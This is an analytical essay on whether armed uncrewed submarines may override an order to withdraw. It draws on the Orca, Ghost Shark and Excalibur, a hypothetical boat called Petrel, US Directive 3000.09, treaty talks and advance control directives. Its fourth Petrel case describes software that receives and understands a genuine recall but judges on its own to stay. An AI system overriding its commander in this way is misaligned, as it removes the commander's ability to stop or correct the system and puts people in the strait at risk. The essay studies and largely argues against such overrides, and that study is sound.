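# Whether an uncrewed submarine may override an order to withdraw, and when force may be used against it

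## Uncrewed submarines and what it means to override an order

An uncrewed submarine is a large underwater vehicle that can carry out a mission for days or months without a person continuously steering it. Navies call the biggest ones extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicles (XLUUVs), a label the US Navy applies to any that are at least 54 inches (about 1.4 metres) in diameter. Navies want them to watch stretches of sea, survey the seabed, lay mines and, more recently, carry other weapons into waters where commanders would hesitate to send a crew. A submerged boat is out of touch with its headquarters for much of a mission, so someone has to decide before it sails what it will do if its commander wants it back early.

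An order to withdraw, also called a recall, is an instruction from the responsible commander to stop the mission and leave the area. There are three main views on how far it should bind an uncrewed submarine. The first is that the boat must always obey. The second is that authority a human gave before departure may continue after contact with that human is lost. The third is that the boat should refuse in rare cases where obeying would do great harm. How much the choice between these views matters depends a good deal on the boats' capabilities, which were fairly limited until recently.

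### The boats

The largest Western uncrewed submarine is the Orca, which Boeing and the shipbuilder HII make for the US Navy. It is 16 metres long, or up to 26 metres with an added payload module that holds 8 tonnes. It runs on batteries when submerged and surfaces to recharge them with diesel generators. Its range is about 6,500 miles, which takes about eleven weeks to cover at its usual speed of 3 knots. The navy expected all five boats of its 2019 order by the end of 2022 but received the first in December 2023. Camargos Pereira (2026), in *SOF Week 2026*, lists the Orca among the vehicles that the US military now operates, with reconnaissance, mine laying and seabed warfare among its tasks.

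More weapons may follow. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Pairs Heavyweight Torpedo with USV in a New Program Effort* reports $50 million in the navy's 2026 budget for Liberator, a containerised torpedo launcher, and infers that it is meant for uncrewed surface vessels and small warships. Quwa's *The US Navy Is Building a Seabed Torpedo Launcher Sized for Orca*, which draws on more years of budget documents, describes Liberator as a launcher that sits on the seabed and fits the Orca's payload module. The programme is classified and the navy declined to comment, so Quwa's account is a reconstruction, though a detailed one. If it is right, an Orca could leave torpedoes on the floor of a strait weeks before they were needed and then go home. Recalling the boat would not remove the torpedoes, or any mines it had laid.

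Australia's Ghost Shark is the Royal Australian Navy's version of the American Dive-XL, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs First Spot In DIU’s XLUUV Prototype Effort*. The defence company Anduril builds both. The Dive-XL is all-electric, can travel more than 2,000 nautical miles without surfacing and takes up to three payload modules, according to Fletcher (2026), *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*. It also fits into a commercial freight container. The US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit picked it in March 2026 for a prototype programme called CAMP, which was to begin with a long demonstration voyage within four months. Anduril's underwater vehicles of all sizes had by then covered 42,355 kilometres in 6,752 hours, according to the company's own figures in Baird Maritime's *US Navy and DIU select American firm for XLUUV project*. At that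 average speed, about 3.4 knots, travelling 2,000 nautical miles would take between three and four weeks.

The Ghost Shark is further along. Australia's navy is already taking delivery of these uncrewed submarines and has openly said it will arm them. The government committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet in September 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). The submarine's exact measurements are not public, but estimates put its length at about 12 metres. The navy received the first in January 2026 and expects dozens, according to N1's *Otkrivene tri dosad čuvane tajne*, a report in Croatian that draws on Australia's ABC. On 19 October 2026 the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, announced three approved payloads, which CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial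 drones, sea mines* lists as up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Altius aerial drones for reconnaissance and strike. N1 quotes an Anduril Australia executive who expects the boat to lay its mines autonomously.

Britain's XV Excalibur, by contrast, is an experimental vessel. The Royal Navy (2025), which unveiled it at Devonport, said it was 12 metres long and two metres wide, displaced 19 tonnes, and would undergo two years of sea trials. RBC-Ukraine quotes Rear Admiral James Parkin as saying it can travel up to 1,000 miles, and describes it as a platform for working out tactics and technical requirements, with no combat role. The Submarine Delivery Agency, the British body that buys submarines, handed it over to the navy in December 2025 (Barton, *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*).

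China and Russia have similar boats. China paraded several large types in Beijing in September 2025, including the AJX-002. According to CNA, the US Navy's intelligence director testified in May 2026 that China is developing undersea sensors, weapons and autonomous vehicles to counter American submarines. Russia is developing at least three designs, Cephalopod, Harpsichord and Sarma-D, and outside analysts describe Cephalopod as armed. Much of the public information about these boats comes from such analysts working from photographs and parade footage, which cannot show how a boat's software responds to a recall.

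### The torpedo launch of September 2026

On 13 September 2026 Excalibur, the boat with no combat role, launched an American Mk 48, a heavyweight torpedo that crewed submarines use against ships and other submarines. The trial took place at the British Underwater Test and Evaluation Centre in Scotland, under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. The torpedo is about 19 feet long, too long for Excalibur's payload bay, and the boat has no torpedo tubes. Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) concluded from video that the torpedo hung from a cradle under the hull. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. and UK navies successfully launch 3,700-pound submarine-sinking torpedo* confirms the external cradle and adds that only seven months passed between approval and launch.

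Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026), which follows the British government, calls the event a live firing. Szondy (2026), in *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch*, and Tom's Hardware both specify an exercise torpedo. An exercise Mk 48 carries instruments in place of its warhead. "Live" probably means only that a real torpedo left a real boat and ran, in which case the two descriptions are compatible.

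In a release quoted by Military Times, the US Navy described the test as a proof of concept that validated the "mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of the weapon with the boat. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reports that engineers added a specialist management system to Excalibur to fire and control the torpedo. The test shows that a 19-tonne uncrewed boat can carry and release a weapon of some 1,700 kilograms, but it is not evidence that software chose a target or a moment to fire. The two navies will address command and control and tactical use in the next phase, Project CUTLASS, using the Dive-XL. They have therefore left for later the work on how a decision to fire, or to stop, reaches such a boat.

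### Four cases in one strait

Seawater limits control of an uncrewed submarine more than distance does. In 2025 Royal Navy operators in Australia controlled Excalibur in British waters, some 10,000 miles away. But radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged boat can exchange ordinary radio messages only by coming up near the surface and raising an antenna. Between exchanges, it acts on the orders it already has.

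This is why people often confuse different things when they speak of a submarine "overriding" a recall. An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed submarine, the *Petrel*, to watch a strait for forty days. The strait is 30 nautical miles wide. Each coast has a territorial sea, the belt over which the coastal state is sovereign, that extends the maximum 12 nautical miles. This leaves a 6-mile corridor down the middle, where the *Petrel* patrols. One coast belongs to an unfriendly state, though there is no war. The submarine carries sonar, cameras and two torpedoes, and it raises its antenna every twelve hours to collect messages.

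The *Petrel*'s departure orders contain some delegated authority, which is permission a human gives before departure for it to take stated actions under stated conditions without asking again. The *Petrel* may follow and record any ship. It may fire on a ship only if that ship is laying mines in the shipping lane. Its navy took this condition from its rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. The permission to fire is also an expiring authority, which means it lapses on the thirtieth day unless a human renews it.

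On the nineteenth day the two governments agree to pull their forces back, and the *Petrel*'s commander sends an order to withdraw. At the time, the boat's sonar is tracking a ship that seems to be dropping mines in the lane, and a tanker is due at dawn. The *Petrel* stays where it is. This could happen in four quite different ways.

**The order never arrives.** The *Petrel* is programmed to avoid detection, so it has kept its antenna down for three days while a patrol craft circles overhead. This is loss of contact, which means any period when the boat cannot receive orders, whether planned, accidental or caused by an enemy. It includes the ordinary twelve hours between antenna times. The boat keeps following its last instructions because it has no others. If that turns out badly, the people who decided what it should do during a long loss of contact are answerable.

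**The order arrives, but the boat cannot authenticate it.** Authentication is the check that an order comes from the boat's own command. In this case, static has damaged the message and the code at the end does not match. An enemy who wanted the strait unwatched would have good reason to send a similar message. The navy's rule for doubtful messages may be sensible or foolish, but a boat that stays under that rule has not overridden an order, because its software cannot establish that one was given.

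**The order arrives and is genuine, but earlier orders tell the boat to continue.** The message passes the check, but the departure orders say that if a ship is laying mines in the lane, the boat must keep tracking it until it leaves, even after a recall. The two human orders conflict, and the software applies a ranking between them that a human fixed in advance. This looks like disobedience to an officer ashore, perhaps one who took over last week and never read that part of the departure orders.

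**The software receives and understands a genuine order to withdraw, but judges that the boat should stay.** The departure orders do not cover this case. The software compares the probable results of leaving and staying, assigns a high probability to the tanker striking a mine, and ranks staying first. Here, "understands" means that the software has decoded the message correctly and matched it to the command to leave, and "judges" means that a calculation nobody dictated in advance favoured staying.

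Only this last case is strictly an override, because the boat receives the order to withdraw, authenticates it and interprets it correctly, but continues without a human telling it to. The other three can end as badly or worse, but they need different remedies. A better antenna schedule might fix the first and a more robust code the second, but neither would help with the fourth.

The boundary between the third and fourth cases is not sharp. Suppose the departure orders had read "stay if leaving would put lives in serious danger". The *Petrel* would be following an earlier order written by a human, but nearly everything that matters (how serious, how likely, whose lives) would be left to the software. A rough test is whether an officer with the departure orders and the sonar record could have predicted that the boat would stay. If so, a human made the decision, but if two careful officers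 would have disagreed, the software made it, even though a human wrote the order. Much of the disagreement over advance authority is about how vague such an order may be.

The announcements about these boats give no sign that any navy wants the fourth case, in which a boat may stay after its commander has told it to leave. There is no such claim in the American release on the torpedo launch, as the press quotes it, or in Conroy's reported remarks on the Ghost Shark's weapons. Officers' public statements point the other way. Captain James Clark, who commands a task force in US Naval Special Warfare, told a conference in May 2026 that the "human is going to tell the machine" what to do and how, according to Camargos Pereira. This evidence is thin, because press releases seldom discuss recall and navies do not publish the rules of engagement that would settle the matter. People argue about overrides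 in the strict sense, but as far as the public record shows, no navy has announced one.

### Two parties who might use force

The four cases look identical from the shore. The commander has recalled the *Petrel*, it has not returned, and there may be no way to know why until somebody recovers the boat and reads its logs. Two parties might want to stop it by force, and their positions have little in common.

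The first is the *Petrel*'s own navy, which knows what the departure orders contain and may fear that the boat will fire a torpedo the day after two governments agreed to step back. Sinking the boat would kill no crew, but the navy has to weigh the loss of an expensive vessel and the danger to anyone nearby against what the boat might do if left alone.

The second is the unfriendly foreign state on the coast. Its officers do not know about any recall. They have found a foreign military craft close to their territorial sea, or inside it if the *Petrel* has drifted across the line. They do not know its purpose, and there is no one aboard to ask. Their ships have the authority of unit self-defence, so they may defend themselves against an attack that is under way or imminent. But sovereign immunity bars a state from boarding, seizing or arresting another state's warships and other government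 vessels. Whether an uncrewed boat counts as a warship is a separate legal question.

Something similar has already happened with a smaller vehicle. On 8 September 2026 Iran claimed to have captured an American underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. According to *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* (Vincent, 2026), it was an older Dive-LD, just under 6 metres long and from the same maker as the Dive-XL, and it was "dead in the water" before the Iranians took it. A drone in that condition could not have obeyed a recall even if it had received one.

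## The view that an order to withdraw must always be obeyed

On the strictest view of the *Petrel*, the boat must return when its commander orders it to, whatever its sonar shows. Its software may choose the route and steer around a trawler, but once a recall has arrived and passed the authentication check, the software may decide only how to leave safely. A recall also cancels any part of the departure orders that conflicts with it. On this view, the navy should never have told the *Petrel* to keep tracking a minelayer even after a recall, because that instruction lets an officer who wrote it weeks ago overrule the officer in command today.

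People who hold this view mostly write about autonomous weapons in general rather than submarines. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, an international civil society coalition, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The US Department of Defense does not support a ban, but its policy calls for the ability to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves. None of these positions, as reported, includes a rule on recalling a submarine, but a submarine that could decide whether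 to obey a recall would be hard to reconcile with any of them.

### Why the commander should have the last word

The legal argument rests on command responsibility. Under that doctrine, commanders are criminally liable for war crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires control because it would be unjust to punish officers for crimes they could not have stopped. If a boat may override a recall, the officer ashore loses the control that justifies the blame, and nobody else can be blamed instead, because a navy cannot court-martial software as it could a sailor who ignored an order.

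This argument needs some repair, because lawyers developed the doctrine for human subordinates, who can commit crimes, and software cannot. A court might well treat the *Petrel* as a weapon instead, and ask whether the officer who sent it acted lawfully. Officers already answer for weapons they cannot stop, such as an artillery shell in flight. That is fair because the shell lands within a minute or two, in a place they chose and know something about. An officer who sent the *Petrel* out nineteen days ago knows far less about what is in the strait tonight, and the ability to recall it partly makes up for that. So the need for recall grows with the length of the mission.

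Even short gaps cause trouble. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the drones search for them one by one and violate the law of war in the process. The article concludes that it is unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original target. The *Petrel* ordinarily goes 36 times as long as those 20 minutes between messages.

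Withdrawal also tends to limit harm. A boat that has left the strait cannot torpedo the wrong ship, collide with a ferry or fall into foreign hands there. After a mistaken recall, the navy has usually lost some days of surveillance and can send the boat back, but a boat that stays by mistake may sink a ship in peacetime, which cannot be undone.

There are exceptions, and the tanker due in the *Petrel*'s strait at dawn looks like one. Defenders of strict obedience can grant that staying would be better that night. They claim that a navy does better with boats that always leave when ordered than with boats that may stay if their software finds a good enough reason, because the software will sometimes find one mistakenly. They can add that the *Petrel* must have had its antenna up to receive the recall. If it can also transmit, it can report the suspected mines before it leaves, and the commander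 can warn the tanker by radio. This saves the tanker without an override, but it fails if the boat cannot transmit or if transmitting would expose it to an enemy.

The political argument for obedience is probably the best one, because it holds even when the software is right about the tanker. On the nineteenth day two governments agreed to pull their forces back, and each will be watching whether the other does. If the *Petrel* stays to track a suspected minelayer, the coastal state sees only a foreign boat that should have gone. It may conclude that the agreement was a trick and keep its own ships in place, and then each government has evidence that the other cheated. A leader negotiating a withdrawal cannot honestly promise it if a recall works only when the boat's software ranks leaving first.

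### What American policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which took effect on 25 January 2023, contains fairly detailed rules for stopping an autonomous weapon. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. The *Petrel* would count as one if it were American, because its orders let it fire on any ship it finds laying mines in the lane. To be only semi-autonomous, it would need an operator to select the specific ship beforehand, not just a general class of targets. Three senior officials would therefore have to approve the boat before formal development, and three again before it entered service, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the review for urgent military need.

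Such a system must complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. A submerged boat with its antenna down cannot obtain input, so in practice it must stop the attack. For example, if the *Petrel*'s navy allowed it to fire only inside the six-mile corridor and the minelayer crossed into the territorial sea, the *Petrel* would have to break off.

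However, the rule on breaking off an attack restricts the boat's use of weapons and has no bearing on whether it stays in the strait. While the minelayer remains in the corridor and the permission to fire is still valid, the rule does not require the *Petrel* to contact anyone before firing.

The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, come closer to addressing recall. They call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That covers a boat that has gone wrong, but not obviously one that is working as designed and that the commander wants back because of a diplomatic agreement. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate a system's functions, which would cover the diplomatic case if the signal got through.

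The directive has no separate rule for lost communications. It mentions the subject only in the glossary, which lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes of failure, along with jamming, human error and coding mistakes. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures to an acceptable level, which according to the same glossary entry does not mean "never engaging targets". The directive does not specify whether a boat that has lost contact should go home, wait or carry on. This is a large gap for an uncrewed submarine, though it may be a small one for a weapon that is in contact most of the time.

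The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not govern the recall of an uncrewed submarine on a survey voyage. It also does not apply to mines, which are among the first weapons that navies have approved for uncrewed submarines.

Under the directive, a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the new word merely followed the department's style guide. The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits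 every weapon and setting. The primer adds that human judgment over force does not mean manual control of the weapon, and that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

The American military therefore holds only a weaker form of the view. It wants to be able to stop its weapons but, as far as the directive shows, it has not decided that every armed boat must be able to receive a recall order.

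### The overdue revision

That may have changed during 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and there was no public sign of a new version by the start of December.

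The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. Some members of Congress would probably know which, because the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and must describe and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service. That notice need not be public. Until a new text appears, the January 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read.

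The memorandum says the update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". AI systems must also be controllable, which in the memorandum means that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and can "take corrective action as needed". *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets this as a requirement on both the AI software and the munitions it directs. An uncrewed submarine meets this requirement only intermittently. Nobody can monitor the *Petrel* between antenna times, and "as needed" leaves open whether corrective action twelve hours late is good enough.

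Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A manufacturer that kept a private means of shutting down its boats, even with good intentions, would appear to breach this. In other respects the memorandum conflicts with the campaigners' aims, since its main purpose is to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "undue bureaucracy". A revised directive could well strengthen the commander's authority over the boat and also make it easier to send the boat out armed.

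### Two more years of talks in Geneva

A treaty could require what the directive leaves open. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary and blinding laser weapons. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

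Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Reuters attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a UN resolution on negotiating an instrument the month before, as Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more optimistic and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

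A binding treaty is still possible, but it will be hard to reach. The convention works by consensus, so the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028. Even a treaty might do little about recall. Thöni expects the experts to sort out which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, and a submarine that carries torpedoes and communicates with its headquarters twice a day could fall into either group. Much would depend on whether "control" in the final text means control at the moment of attack or control over the mission as a whole. In the meantime, the existing law of war requires whoever sends the boat to distinguish civilian from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, but no treaty yet obliges a navy to keep an armed boat within reach of a recall.

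### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 set rules for weapons at sea that their owners can no longer control. It deals with automatic contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them. Loose mines from the Russo-Japanese War had kept sinking civilian ships after the fighting ended. The convention forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. An hour is long enough for a fleeing ship to drop mines in the path of a pursuer, but it limits how far a live mine can drift. Anchored mines may stay active for longer, but they must become harmless as soon as they break loose. Torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

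The convention does not cover an uncrewed submarine, which is neither a mine nor set off by contact, but the reasoning behind it might carry over. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) suggest one might well argue that armed autonomous submarines are sophisticated free-floating mines and that states should prohibit them for the same reason. Drifting mines threaten freedom of navigation, the right of all ships to use the high seas. States banned long-lived drifting mines even though the chance that a given mine will hit a given ship is tiny. Similarly, merchant ships might avoid waters where armed submarines were known to operate, even if the submarines almost never made mistakes. If enough ships stay in port, the right to navigate is worth little, whether or not their owners' fear is reasonable.

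Sparrow and Lucas also offer the American CAPTOR as a counterexample. It is a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. The system listens for an approaching enemy submarine and launches the torpedo without a human decision at the time. Versions of it have been in use since 1979 without significant international outcry, so perhaps states do not much mind weapons that fire on their own, even in open waters.

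They give three reasons for caution about this conclusion, and all three count against the *Petrel*. Unlike the *Petrel*, CAPTOR stays where its owner put it. It also attacks submarines, so merchant crews on the surface have little to fear from it, whereas the *Petrel* may fire on surface ships. Finally, when they wrote, CAPTOR had caused no known civilian deaths, and opinion could change quickly after the first autonomous attack on a passenger ship. The lack of protest may also be because few people have heard of CAPTOR. The lack of protest is better evidence about the seabed torpedo launcher that the US Navy is reportedly building, which would also stay put, but only if the launcher targets submarines.

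A drifting mine is not a very good match for the *Petrel* either. It goes wherever the current takes it and explodes against any hull, while the *Petrel* can hold its position and has some ability to tell one ship from another. The 1907 rules treat a weapon that stays in place more leniently than one that drifts, so a boat that reliably keeps to its patrol area resembles an anchored mine more than a drifting one. On this reading, the boat most like a drifting mine is one that has lost track of its position. A rule modelled on the convention would make the *Petrel* disable its torpedoes as soon as its navigation failed, much as an anchored mine must become harmless when its cable snaps.

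If a navy did apply the one-hour limit literally, the *Petrel* could rarely be armed. It is out of contact for twelve hours at a time, so its torpedoes would be live only for the first hour after each antenna time.

The comparison also supports strict obedience less than it first seems to. A drifting mine cannot receive orders, and the 1907 rule relies on a timer to make it safe. Sparrow and Lucas argue that the reasoning behind a separate duty, to record where mines lie so that they can be cleared after a war, implies that autonomous weapons must reliably "render themselves harmless on instruction or after some defined period". Because either method is enough, a boat that cannot hear a recall would satisfy their condition if its permission to fire lapsed on a set date. The law of mines is thus a good argument against leaving an armed boat active indefinitely, but a navy could meet it by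 setting a time limit on the boat's authority to fire, without requiring the boat to obey a recall.

### Whether a boat beyond reach should carry weapons

A navy can easily write software that never overrides a recall, but the *Petrel* would still be in the strait three days later if it had missed the order because it kept its antenna down to avoid a patrol craft. Some people therefore draw the stricter conclusion that a boat should carry no weapons if a navy cannot reliably recall it. Stop Killer Robots' demand for a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control implies something close to this, at least if being out of contact for hours or days counts as a lack of control. The comparison with drifting mines has a similar implication. The argument about command responsibility supports the same conclusion, because an officer is no better able to stop a boat that cannot be reached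 than one that ignores orders.

How much this rules out depends on what "reliably" means. If a recall must take effect within minutes, no submerged boat that communicates by raising an antenna qualifies. If twelve hours is soon enough, the *Petrel* qualifies on a normal day but not when the patrol craft is overhead. A recall is also most likely to matter on those days, since patrols tend to increase in a crisis.

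The naval reply is that a submarine is useful because it stays hidden, which requires silence. Any emission risks revealing its presence and location, so Sparrow and Lucas, who do not speak for any navy, write that the capacity to operate autonomously "is a requirement for an effective unmanned submersible". A boat that surfaced every hour to receive orders would be easy to find and sink. The Congressional Research Service gives a related reason for wanting autonomous weapons in general: they could operate where an enemy has jammed or cut communications. If uncrewed boats may carry weapons only when they are in frequent contact, navies could not use armed ones in those places.

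This is a fair point about armed patrols near a hostile coast, but it is an overstatement to say that disarming the boats would remove their main use. Much of what navies have so far wanted from uncrewed submarines is reconnaissance and seabed survey, which need stealth but not weapons. The reply will become stronger as navies arm more of the boats.

Between armed and unarmed, there is also the option of a boat whose weapons stay locked until a human sends a fresh order to release them. If it lost contact, it would be unable to fire them, even if a recall could not reach it. The Altius drones that Australia plans to put on the Ghost Shark may already work in a similar way. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the chief executive of Anduril, their maker, said that an operator must make the final decision on whether an Altius engages a target. An Altius in the air can use radio even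 though the submarine that launched it cannot, so a person could still call off the strike after the boat had gone silent. A mine cannot be called off in this way once the boat has laid it and left, unless its makers have given it a timer or some way to receive a signal.

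## The view that authority given before departure may outlast contact

A naval mine goes on working after the ship that laid it has left, and the officer who ordered the minefield is responsible for what it sinks. Some people think command of an uncrewed submarine can work similarly. A commander who decides before departure what the boat is for, what it may do and how it should handle trouble is still in command while it is silent, because it is carrying out those decisions. On this view, the *Petrel* may stay in the strait for the three days its antenna is down, and may fire on a minelayer during that time, if its orders allow both.

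Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, defends a similar view about weapons in general in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He argues that once a human starts a sequence of actions meant to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it "without further human oversight", within set limits of law, space and time. He thinks it unrealistic to require that a human be able to intervene throughout. The American CBU-105 bomb, for example, releases 40 submunitions that each pick out an armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising a single bomb would take 40 people.

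But the *Petrel*'s sequence lasts forty days, and Work's own history of these weapons suggests that duration matters. LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any it found. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong things, especially in a larger or longer search. A data link would have helped, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack. LOCAAS could search only until its fuel ran out, and its search area was slightly smaller than an eight-nautical-mile stretch of the *Petrel*'s corridor.

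Some writers also hold that whoever authorises an attack must know enough about the target and its surroundings, including any civilians there. Defenders of advance authority therefore have to explain how someone can command a boat for weeks without knowing what is in front of it. They have taken their explanations from military tradition and medicine.

### Mission command

Mission command means giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose the means. It goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has made it its overarching philosophy of command, according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*. The commander decides how much risk is acceptable and states an intent, which covers the operation's purpose, general method and desired end result. Subordinates then make local decisions within that intent without asking. Australian doctrine calls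 this "disciplined initiative" and treats it as a duty.

Submarine services have little choice but to rely on authority given before departure, because a crewed submarine on patrol can listen for messages at intervals but transmits as little as possible. Its captain sails with orders on the purpose of the patrol, the area and the use of weapons, and decides most other things alone, perhaps for weeks. In an extreme example, each new British prime minister writes a letter to the captains of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so a captain might have to carry out the order after the prime minister who wrote it has died.

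A captain also differs from the *Petrel* in ways that weaken the comparison. Captains who receive a loosely worded aim can ask themselves what the admiral would have wanted. They have trained with other officers for twenty years, follow the news, and know that a court martial may examine their choice. Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment, which Hepworth and colleagues discuss, found that mutual trust, one of the main principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines, and that intent, orders and initiative carry over only in part. Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust but conclude that the other principles do carry over, with some limits. They base this partly on a fictional mission that they wrote themselves.

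### Devitt's advance control directive

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" while looking for a way to keep humans responsible for machines that act too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise. Her examples of slow operations include long underwater surveillance, because nobody can pay attention to a boat that does almost nothing for weeks. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document that a commander signs before departure to govern the machine while nobody can intervene.

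Well before the signature, a team of the commander, lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience simulates the mission repeatedly. If the mission is slow, they speed up the simulation so that the commander can follow the machine's decisions. A simulated *Petrel* might get through its forty days in an afternoon, meeting a minelayer in one run and a fishing fleet in the next. The team uses these runs to work out which actions the machine may take and what should trigger them.

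The commander then prepares and signs the directive. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each state:

- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
- the conditions in which it can operate
- the missions the directive authorises, and their limits
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and appetite for risk
- who is responsible for which behaviour
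- safety procedures
- how to manage and recover a damaged machine
- what records it must keep

Once at sea, the submarine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the actions specified for them, and transmits a record when contact resumes.

Investigators would trace responsibility afterwards by comparing that record with the directive, which separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised. If the *Petrel* fired on a ship that matched the authorised description, the commander would answer for it. If its sonar software had mistaken a ferry for a minelayer, investigators would examine the maker's role as well. Senior officers would need only a summary of the directive, but Devitt suggests they should accept ultimate responsibility for sending the machine out. She rejects the approach Australia was considering for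 self-driving cars, under which the company answers for the software's errors, because acts of war are political and particular people must answer for them.

But Devitt holds that commanders who sign are responsible only if they chose freely, knew the relevant facts and were capable of the decision. An officer who signed after seeing half the test results would not meet these conditions, and the blame would presumably move to whoever withheld the rest. She also wants directives to cover inaction, such as whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded ship with civilians aboard should help them if doing so would give away its position. The *Petrel*'s commander ought to have answered a similar question about the tanker before the boat sailed.

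Devitt's proposal is still only a method. It sets no legal requirements or limits for particular weapons, and she notes that Australia, her case study, has not committed to the idea.

The view is also hard to reconcile with mission command. A human subordinate gets a short order and works out the rest, whereas Devitt expects a machine's directive to spell out many more options and decision paths. The Prussians favoured short orders because detailed plans tend to fail once fighting starts. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. A directive can specify what the *Petrel* should do about a minelayer, but someone will eventually put an object in the lane that the simulations didn't cover.

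### How far the medical comparison goes

Devitt's model is the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding even when they were too ill to speak for themselves. It is a precedent for a life-or-death decision that takes effect when the person who made it can no longer take part.

But patients who refuse a ventilator are deciding about their own bodies, while a commander who authorises a torpedo is deciding about the bodies of the sailors on the minelayer, who have not consented. Devitt answers a related objection, that commanders risk nothing by signing, by arguing that they risk blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having been responsible for something wrong. Those risks might well make commanders careful, but they do not give commanders authority over the sailors.

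Their authority has to come from the law and from the state they serve, so a directive can pass on only what the commander could lawfully have ordered in person. In a war that may include sinking enemy warships on sight. In a peacetime strait it includes very little beyond defence against an attack, and it is doubtful whether a commander could pass on the *Petrel*'s permission to fire on minelayers. Careful drafting cannot add to what the commander was entitled to order.

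The comparison with care directives is more useful as a guide to procedure. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient wrote it after long, well-informed conversations with doctors than after one short conversation. An inquiry into a sinking could similarly examine how many scenarios the commander worked through before departure and what advice the commander received.

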